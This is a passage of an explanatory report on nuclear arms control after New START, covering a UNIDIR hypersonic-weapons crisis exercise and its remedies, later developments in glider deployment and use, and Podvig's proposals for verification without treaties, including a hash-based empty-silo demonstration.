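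Teams that used hypersonic weapons liked the uncertainty about their warheads as long as they thought they had the advantage of moving first, but their targets and the onlookers did not like it. The first users changed their minds when other teams acquired and used the weapons too. When one team fired what it called a "conventional" hypersonic weapon, another told the Security Council that no such use could count as conventional. The study had predicted this kind of disagreement, because a defender might treat the weapon as strategic even if it knew that the warhead was not nuclear.

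The signals were unclear in other ways. Some participants thought having the weapons was itself a signal, and teams that used them sometimes got reactions they hadn't foreseen. Teams boasted about their technology while rivals questioned whether it worked. With hypersonic weapons in the region, opposing sides also tried to keep their ground troops and surface ships out of direct fighting.

Once one team had used the weapons, teams without them tried to obtain the technology or buy complete systems. In both crises somebody proposed a moratorium on testing or use, but the others took it seriously only after they had tested and proven the technology themselves.

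Many participants said hypersonic weapons affected the course of the crises without deciding them. Another view was that the weapons were not distinctive and made no difference. Supporters of a moratorium similarly argued that slower cruise missiles could often do the same job.

The exercise can't settle this disagreement. Borrie and Porras warn that people who know an exercise is about hypersonic weapons may be primed to use them or to avoid them. Some participants found it hard to take into account alliances and international institutions, which might calm a real crisis. The report describes no second run of the same crises with ordinary missiles, so we can't compare the results. The exercise is better evidence of how officials may misread each other than of what hypersonic weapons add.

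### Possible remedies

Borrie, Dowler and Podvig list many possible measures without choosing among them. The main ones, with the difficulties that they or the exercise identified, are these:

| Measure | Intended benefit | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of flights and tests | Fewer surprises for warning systems | China is outside the Hague Code of Conduct, under which states report missile launches |
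| A hotline between China and the United States | A quick explanation in a crisis | The other side may not believe it |
| Talks on doctrine | Each side learns how the others would use or interpret gliders | States want gliders for different reasons |
| A ban on flight tests | Slower development | States may hurry to finish testing first |
| Treaty limits or a complete ban | Fewer gliders, or none | States would need a way to verify it, and some think gliders give them a real advantage |

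They also mention export controls, promises not to target certain facilities, and de-alerting, which many participants in the 2018 meeting favoured. They suggest that an agreement that also covers other strategic weapons might be more realistic than one on gliders alone, because missile defence is an important reason for building gliders.

None of these measures would show a defender what is inside an approaching glider. Notifications work best for tests, since an attacker has little reason to warn its target. Talks could help if a state persuaded others that all its gliders were conventional, but that would require trust. Only a ban would remove the uncertainty about warheads, but states are least likely to accept it.

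The hotline proposal is in tension with the doubts about hotlines in Podvig's chapter for UNIDIR's *Understanding Nuclear Weapon Risks* (2017). The 2019 study cites that chapter and partly repeats those doubts when it warns that an attacker's explanation may fail to reassure. Yet it calls a hotline between China and the United States especially important. The authors knew of no such crisis channel between those two countries, so the two positions are compatible if a poor channel is better than none. But they do not make that argument, and because the study has three authors, it is impossible to say whose view prevailed. Participants in the 2019 exercise were more favourable, and several wanted to explore hotlines and launch notifications for strategic crises in general.

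### What has happened since 2019

The study correctly expected the American, Russian and Chinese gliders to be ready within a decade, with one entering service as early as 2019. Russia deployed Avangard that year, and Heller dates China's deployment of a shorter-range glider to 2020. The United States took longer. On 19 November 2026 a US Army general confirmed that the first battery of Dark Eagle, a ground-launched glider with a range of about 2,775 km, was ready for combat, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Army Deploys First Battery of Dark Eagle Hypersonic Missiles* (2026).

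The estimate of about a dozen a side has held up well for Russia. *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists 12 Avangard launchers with one glider each, and Kristensen and colleagues think the second of the two regiments may not yet be fully operational. Those 12 gliders account for less than 1 per cent of the roughly 1,800 strategic warheads that they estimate Russia has deployed. The American number may go higher. A Dark Eagle battery has four launchers with two missiles each, so the three batteries that the army has fielded or is preparing would have 24 missiles ready to fire. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the United States, unlike Russia and China, is not known to have plans to put nuclear warheads on gliders. If the other side believes this, it will be less uncertain about whether an American glider is carrying a nuclear warhead.

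The study was too pessimistic about New START, describing an agreement to include gliders as unlikely. The treaty defined a ballistic missile as one with "a ballistic trajectory over most of its flight path", which a glider does not have. The United States therefore held that gliders were exempt, and the Senate recorded this view when it approved the treaty in 2010. Russia had also said that weapons without ballistic trajectories should not count, though it seemed willing to discuss the matter.

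Avangard needed no such agreement, because the glider sits on an SS-19, an old intercontinental missile that the treaty already covered, and Russia accepted that the missile still counted with a glider on top. Russia showed the system to American officials from 24 to 26 November 2019 to keep the treaty "viable and effective", according to a defence ministry statement quoted in Dahlgren's *Russia Shows Avangard Hypersonic Weapon to United States*. Heller writes that Russia shared the American view that gliders were exempt. That matches Russia's earlier statements but not how it treated Avangard.

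Counting had practical value because, as the Carnegie Endowment (2019) explained, Russia had to notify the United States when it produced, deployed or moved a weapon covered by the treaty, and each one carried a unique identifier that inspectors could follow. Podvig noticed a remaining gap in the inspections, which counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid their details, and a cover big enough for a glider could also hide several ordinary warheads. Radiation detectors might have resolved this, but the treaty had no procedure for using them that way. The problem stopped mattering in practice when Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty later expired.

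The authors also warned that states might widen the conditions for using nuclear weapons. Russia's 2024 doctrine names hypersonic vehicles among the weapons whose massed launch across Russia's border could justify a nuclear response. But it also lists aircraft, drones and cruise missiles, and Kristensen and colleagues link the broader wording mainly to tensions over the war in Ukraine. They say it is unclear whether Russia's actual plans have changed.

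Russia has used hypersonic missiles in its war against Ukraine. On 18 March 2022 it fired a Kinzhal, an air-launched ballistic missile, at an underground arms depot in western Ukraine. Heller calls this the first known use of a hypersonic weapon in combat and reports that Ukraine has since intercepted several Kinzhals. In November 2024 Russia struck the city of Dnipro with a new missile, the Oreshnik. Lewis and Stein (2024), in *The Oreshnik IRBM*, describe this as apparently the first combat use of an intermediate-range ballistic missile, though Russia fired it over a shorter distance and with conventional warheads.

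Both missiles can also carry nuclear warheads, so Ukraine and its allies faced the warhead problem in real attacks, and no nuclear exchange followed. This is only a limited test of the study's argument, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons with which to respond and neither missile is the kind of long-range glider the argument is about. Bloomberg's *Why the US Is Playing Catch-Up on Hypersonic Weapons* (2026) reported that American officers asked in April 2026 to send Dark Eagle to the Middle East for possible use against Iran, which also had no nuclear weapons.

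So far, hypersonic weapons look more like a further step in missile development than a revolution. Defenders have shot down some of the missiles, and many of the risks in the study also apply to older weapons that can carry either kind of warhead. Gliders add a longer period in which nobody knows where the weapon is going. How a nuclear-armed state would behave during that period is still unknown.

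## What does Podvig propose when nuclear-armed states cannot agree on a treaty?

Podvig proposes that states keep their nuclear weapons in storage, let others inspect the sites that should hold none, and publish proof of their own good conduct even when no treaty requires it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each up to ten inspections a year at the other's missile, submarine and bomber bases.

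Inspections and data exchanges under New START stopped well before the treaty expired. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and although both Russia and the United States promised to respect the treaty's limits, they no longer checked each other's compliance in these ways. In *Verification Without a Treaty* (September 2025), Patton and Podvig predicted that a new binding agreement between the two countries would be extremely difficult to reach, and doubted that China would join formal talks. Podvig has spoken on the subject since the treaty expired, including at a US State Department briefing on arms control after New START on 17 March 2026. His public list of talks gives only their titles, so his UNIDIR reports remain the best guide to his proposals.

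### Moving the warheads away

The earliest of these proposals concerns non-strategic nuclear weapons, the shorter-range bombs and missiles that New START did not cover. *Lock them Up* (Podvig and Serrat, 2017) puts their number at about 180 American bombs in five NATO countries and 2,000 Russian warheads. *Nuclear Weapons in Europe after the INF Treaty* (Podvig, 2020) puts the 2020 American figure at about 150.

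Neither side normally keeps these weapons mounted on aircraft or missiles. Podvig and Serrat propose making that practice binding and moving the warheads farther from the forces that would use them. NATO keeps its American bombs in vaults beneath the aircraft shelters, up to four in each, so a crew could load them with little need to move them first. The proposal would move the bombs to bunkers at one or more European bases, away from the airfields, or back to a storage complex in New Mexico.

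Russia says its non-strategic warheads are already in central storage, which probably means twelve large sites. It also has 34 smaller sites, many of them near operational bases, and in a crisis it could send warheads there or straight to the troops. The proposal would keep the smaller sites west of the Urals empty of non-strategic weapons in peacetime. To use a weapon, Russia would have to order its release, drive it to a base that might be several hundred kilometres away, and mount it. Each step takes time and needs a deliberate decision, and satellites might detect the convoy. An opponent who has checked that a base holds no warheads also has less reason to fear that a missile fired from it is nuclear.

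Inspectors would visit the smaller sites and the NATO air bases but not the central stores. Neither side would have to reveal how many warheads it owns, a demand that blocked earlier attempts at an agreement.

The arrangement's main weakness is that either side could suspend it in a crisis and deploy its weapons. Podvig and Serrat deliberately allow this because they only want to rule out day-to-day deployment. But moving warheads out of storage during a crisis could start the kind of race that Podvig fears with de-alerted missiles. Russia reportedly practised such a transfer in February 2013.

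Podvig suggests starting without a treaty. Both sides would declare that they will keep the weapons in storage, then invite each other to disused storage sites to try out the inspections, and negotiate a binding agreement when relations allow.

### Why an empty bunker is easier to inspect

Inspecting a real warhead is hard because its design is secret. Inspectors must confirm that the object is genuine without learning how it works, and then track it until someone dismantles it. Inspecting an empty bunker doesn't risk revealing a warhead's design. If inspectors find a suspicious object there, the host only has to show that it is not nuclear, and can let them measure its radiation.

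Podvig, Snyder and Wan (2018) based their proposal in *Evidence of absence* on this difference. They point out that most past withdrawals of nuclear weapons were not directly checked. When Russia removed nuclear weapons from Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine in the 1990s, for example, other countries relied on circumstantial evidence or on the removal of the missiles.

New START already contained a suitable test. Plutonium gives off neutrons, so inspectors first measured the neutron background and then placed a detector between 7 centimetres and 2 metres from the object. The treaty set the threshold at the average background count plus four times its square root. If the background averaged 100 counts, the threshold would be 140, and random variation would very rarely push an object without plutonium above it.

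The test cannot detect a weapon that uses only highly enriched uranium, because such a weapon emits too few neutrons. The authors think these weapons are less likely in today's arsenals, but inspectors would need another method to rule them out. A host could also hide a warhead from the test by shielding it. To address this on bombers, New START barred hosts from using containers for the objects they removed for inspection, though it allowed soft covers.

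Hosts might also move weapons out before the inspectors arrive. The host had to stop moving missiles, and any vehicle large enough to hold one, within an hour of learning which base the inspectors had chosen. Warheads are much smaller, so a similar rule for them would have to cover ordinary vans. A Soviet estimate from the 1980s put the weight of one American submarine warhead at about 92 kg.

Even a perfect inspection would show only that a site is empty that day. The authors therefore suggest that states also dismantle the equipment that lets a base store warheads for long periods. An aircraft could still bring weapons in during an emergency, but the base could not store them for long.

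UNIDIR tried the idea in the field in March 2023. According to *Projects on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2025), a summary of Podvig's work, the Menzingen Verification Experiment was a mock inspection to confirm that a military site held no nuclear weapons. The Swiss Armed Forces provided a former air-defence facility near Menzingen. Podvig edited the report on the experiment and wrote its chapter on non-deployment. The team also studied what satellite images could add. Because Switzerland has no nuclear weapons, an exercise there can show whether a procedure is practical, but not whether a nuclear-armed state would allow it on its own bases.

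### Proof without inspectors

All these inspections require two willing governments, so Patton and Podvig ask what one government could do alone. They describe verification as combining three activities: watching other states, cooperating with them through inspections and data exchanges, and judging what the evidence means. Without a treaty, the cooperation mostly disappears, but watching and judging may be enough.

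In 1991 and 1992, for instance, Washington and Moscow each promised to remove nuclear weapons from their surface ships, with no provision for checking. Because US military planning and purchasing are so open, outsiders can be certain that the United States did so. They have good reason to think Russia did too, but they are less certain because it is more secretive.

Voluntary openness is flawed because the host decides what to show. In January 2019 Russia displayed its 9M729 cruise missile to foreign military attachés to answer the American charge that the missile violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The United States was not persuaded and left the treaty that August.

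Demonstrative verification is meant to be harder to dismiss. A state makes a specific promise and publishes a detailed protocol for proving that it is keeping that promise. The proof relies on open data that anyone can check, such as commercial satellite images, rather than on intelligence estimates. Independent observers might also take part. Because the state wants to be believed, it can make the observers' work easier, for example by lighting the inside of a missile silo.

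### The empty silo

The most developed example is a state with 300 missile silos that promises to load no more than 100. It wants to prove that the other 200 are empty without revealing which ones they are, since that would help an attacker choose targets. The procedure works like this:

1. The state publishes the names and coordinates of all 300 silos.
2. It writes a secret, numbered list of the 200 empty ones and adds a long random number to each entry.
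3. It runs each entry through SHA-256, a standard algorithm that turns text into a code called a hash, and publishes the 200 codes. Outsiders can't work out the silo from the code, but the state can't change an entry without changing its code.
4. Every six months, on the day before a demonstration, a public source of random numbers selects two entries. The authors suggest a service run by the University of Chile, which uses earthquake signals and data from Santiago's public transport, among other sources.
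5. The state reveals those two entries, and anyone can recompute the codes to check them. The same random number then selects one of the two silos.
6. The next day the state opens that silo for everyone to see.

In the example, the Chilean number selects entries 138 and 142, and then silo D-96. The example shows only the first eight characters of each code, but a working system would need all 64. With only eight, a state could use a computer to quickly find two entries whose codes match, and decide later which one to reveal.

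If the state cheats by loading 150 silos, only 150 are empty, so 50 of the 200 entries must be false. If those entries name loaded silos, each demonstration has a one-in-four chance of exposing the state, and the state has about a 32 per cent chance of going undetected for two years. It could unload the extra missiles before each selection and put them back afterwards, but Patton and Podvig answer that this would take 100 loading and unloading operations every six months, which other countries would probably notice.

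A state could cheat more effectively by listing 50 of the empty silos twice, so that it always had an empty one to show. The authors propose selecting two entries instead of one to guard against this, but they admit that the chance of finding a duplicate is small. In this case it is about 1 in 400 each time. If the state had to keep the same list for ten years, observers could compare all the entries it had revealed, and the chance would rise to about 80 per cent. But the proposal lets the state issue a new list whenever it likes, so observers would lose that advantage.

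Two other details need work. The authors say that a day's notice is too short for the state to remove a missile, yet they estimate that removing the warheads takes at least several hours and removing the missile several more, so a fast crew might manage both in a day. They also say that ten years of demonstrations would disclose only 20 empty silos, but the state reveals two entries each time, so the number could be 40. Neither problem defeats the proposal. The state could select the silo only a few hours ahead, and disclosing 40 out of 200 would still leave an attacker uncertain.

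Showing that the silo is empty is difficult. The best commercial satellites can pick out details about 30 cm across, but existing photographs of open silos seldom show whether there is a missile inside. Radar satellites work through cloud, but their images take more expertise to read. A simpler solution is to leave the cover open for a long time, since no state is likely to expose a nuclear missile to the weather. The state could also livestream the opening and paint a distinctive pattern beside the silo. A satellite could photograph the pattern a week later to confirm where the video was made.

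The United States has 450 silos, of which about 400 hold missiles. China has built about 350 new ones, and independent experts estimated in 2025 that it had loaded only around 30. China might gain most from demonstrating that silos are empty, because rivals who don't know how many are loaded may plan for all of them, but it might also value that uncertainty. Patton and Podvig propose trying the procedure first at an empty American silo, a training silo or a former launch silo in Kazakhstan.

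### Storage sites and satellites

The arrangement for warheads in storage is simpler. A state could put heavy barriers in front of its bunkers and fit them with metal reflectors that show up clearly to radar satellites. If somebody moved a barrier to get a warhead out, later images might reveal the movement, even if they put the barrier back almost exactly where it was. Ordinary shipping containers might work too. Patton and Podvig acknowledge that nobody has properly documented whether satellites can detect such small movements, and propose an experiment in an open field to find out.

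This would be most useful in a crisis, when a state could show that it is not preparing its weapons. It could also backfire, because it would look alarming if a barrier had to be removed for maintenance at a tense moment. The paper suggests announcing such work in advance.

In space, a state would publish a satellite's orbit and declare that the satellite is not meant to threaten others. The US military already publishes orbits for most satellites, but the operator's own data are more accurate. They also help observers find a satellite again after it manoeuvres, which can take days if it is in a high orbit. Radar companies, academic telescope networks and skilled amateurs could check the published orbits.

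The evidence here is weaker, because a satellite's orbit doesn't reveal what the satellite can do. A jammer can look like a communications payload, and a weapon designed to ram other satellites can pass for an inspection craft. Patton and Podvig concede that outsiders could rarely verify a description of a satellite. They argue that willingness to publish one is a fairly strong sign of peaceful intent, but a state with something to hide could publish a false description just as easily. Their advice that states not trail other countries' satellites at all is more convincing.

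### What a state could still hide

A state that runs its own verification could show only what suits it. The silo procedure largely prevents this, because a random number determines which silo is selected and the state has already committed itself to the list. The satellite proposal still lets the state be selective, since it decides which satellites to include and how accurate the data will be.

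A state could also stop giving demonstrations whenever it wanted. Patton and Podvig do not address this problem directly, though they say their method cannot replace treaties. Treaties do not reliably prevent this either, as Russia showed when it suspended New START. A missed demonstration would at least be public, and other governments could ask why. But a government that expected to need more missiles might never make the promise, so the method is likely to attract mainly states that already intend to show restraint.

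The most serious problem with demonstrative verification is that a state could hide activity elsewhere. The method can support a narrow promise about known sites, but it can't establish the size of an arsenal. Proof that 200 silos are empty gives no information about missiles on submarines or trucks, or about warheads in storage. The authors say that their approach could extend to submarines and mobile launchers but would be more complicated there, and they accept that remote monitoring limits what it can achieve. Other states would go on using their own intelligence to look for what the demonstration leaves out, as they do under a treaty.

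### Talks among experts

UNIDIR has also tried to keep people talking while governments were not negotiating. In July 2020 it began an informal dialogue on disarmament, deterrence and strategic arms control, and it published the results on 1 September 2021. UNIDIR's *Key Actions to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2021) states that the experts took part in a personal capacity. They were not there to negotiate, and their conclusions bound no government.

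About twenty participants put their names to UNIDIR's *Identifying Collaborative Actions to Reduce Today's Nuclear Dangers*, though they did not necessarily endorse every recommendation. They came from 14 countries, including the United States, Russia, China and India. Former foreign ministers Margot Wallström of Sweden and Marty Natalegawa of Indonesia took part. Podvig is not listed as a participant or a convener, but his colleagues John Borrie and Wilfred Wan were among the six conveners.

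The group wanted arms control to cover missile defences, precise conventional weapons, anti-satellite and cyber capabilities, and artificial intelligence, because all of these increasingly affect nuclear forces. It made several recommendations on technology:

- The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty should agree not to probe or attack each other's nuclear command systems by cyber means.
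- Russia and the United States should assess together how new military technologies affect stability, and look for ways to limit the harm.
- States without nuclear weapons should help negotiate rules for space, cyberspace and advanced conventional weapons such as hypersonic systems, since some of them have these capabilities too.

The findings list artificial intelligence as a concern but propose no specific rule for it. They also call for governments to look for practical steps that each could take alone or in parallel. Patton and Podvig later worked out a similar approach in detail.

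Plans for the dialogue relied on Russian–American talks that began in July 2021, but Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 disrupted them. UNIDIR held another round in 2022, in which participants discussed the consequences of the war. In June 2023, it brought 79 people from 60 states to Montreux to discuss how to revive the deadlocked Conference on Disarmament, according to UNIDIR's *The future of WMD arms control*. They too attended in a personal capacity. UNIDIR's retreat for experts from the five recognised nuclear powers and its 2019 hypersonic exercise were not negotiations either.
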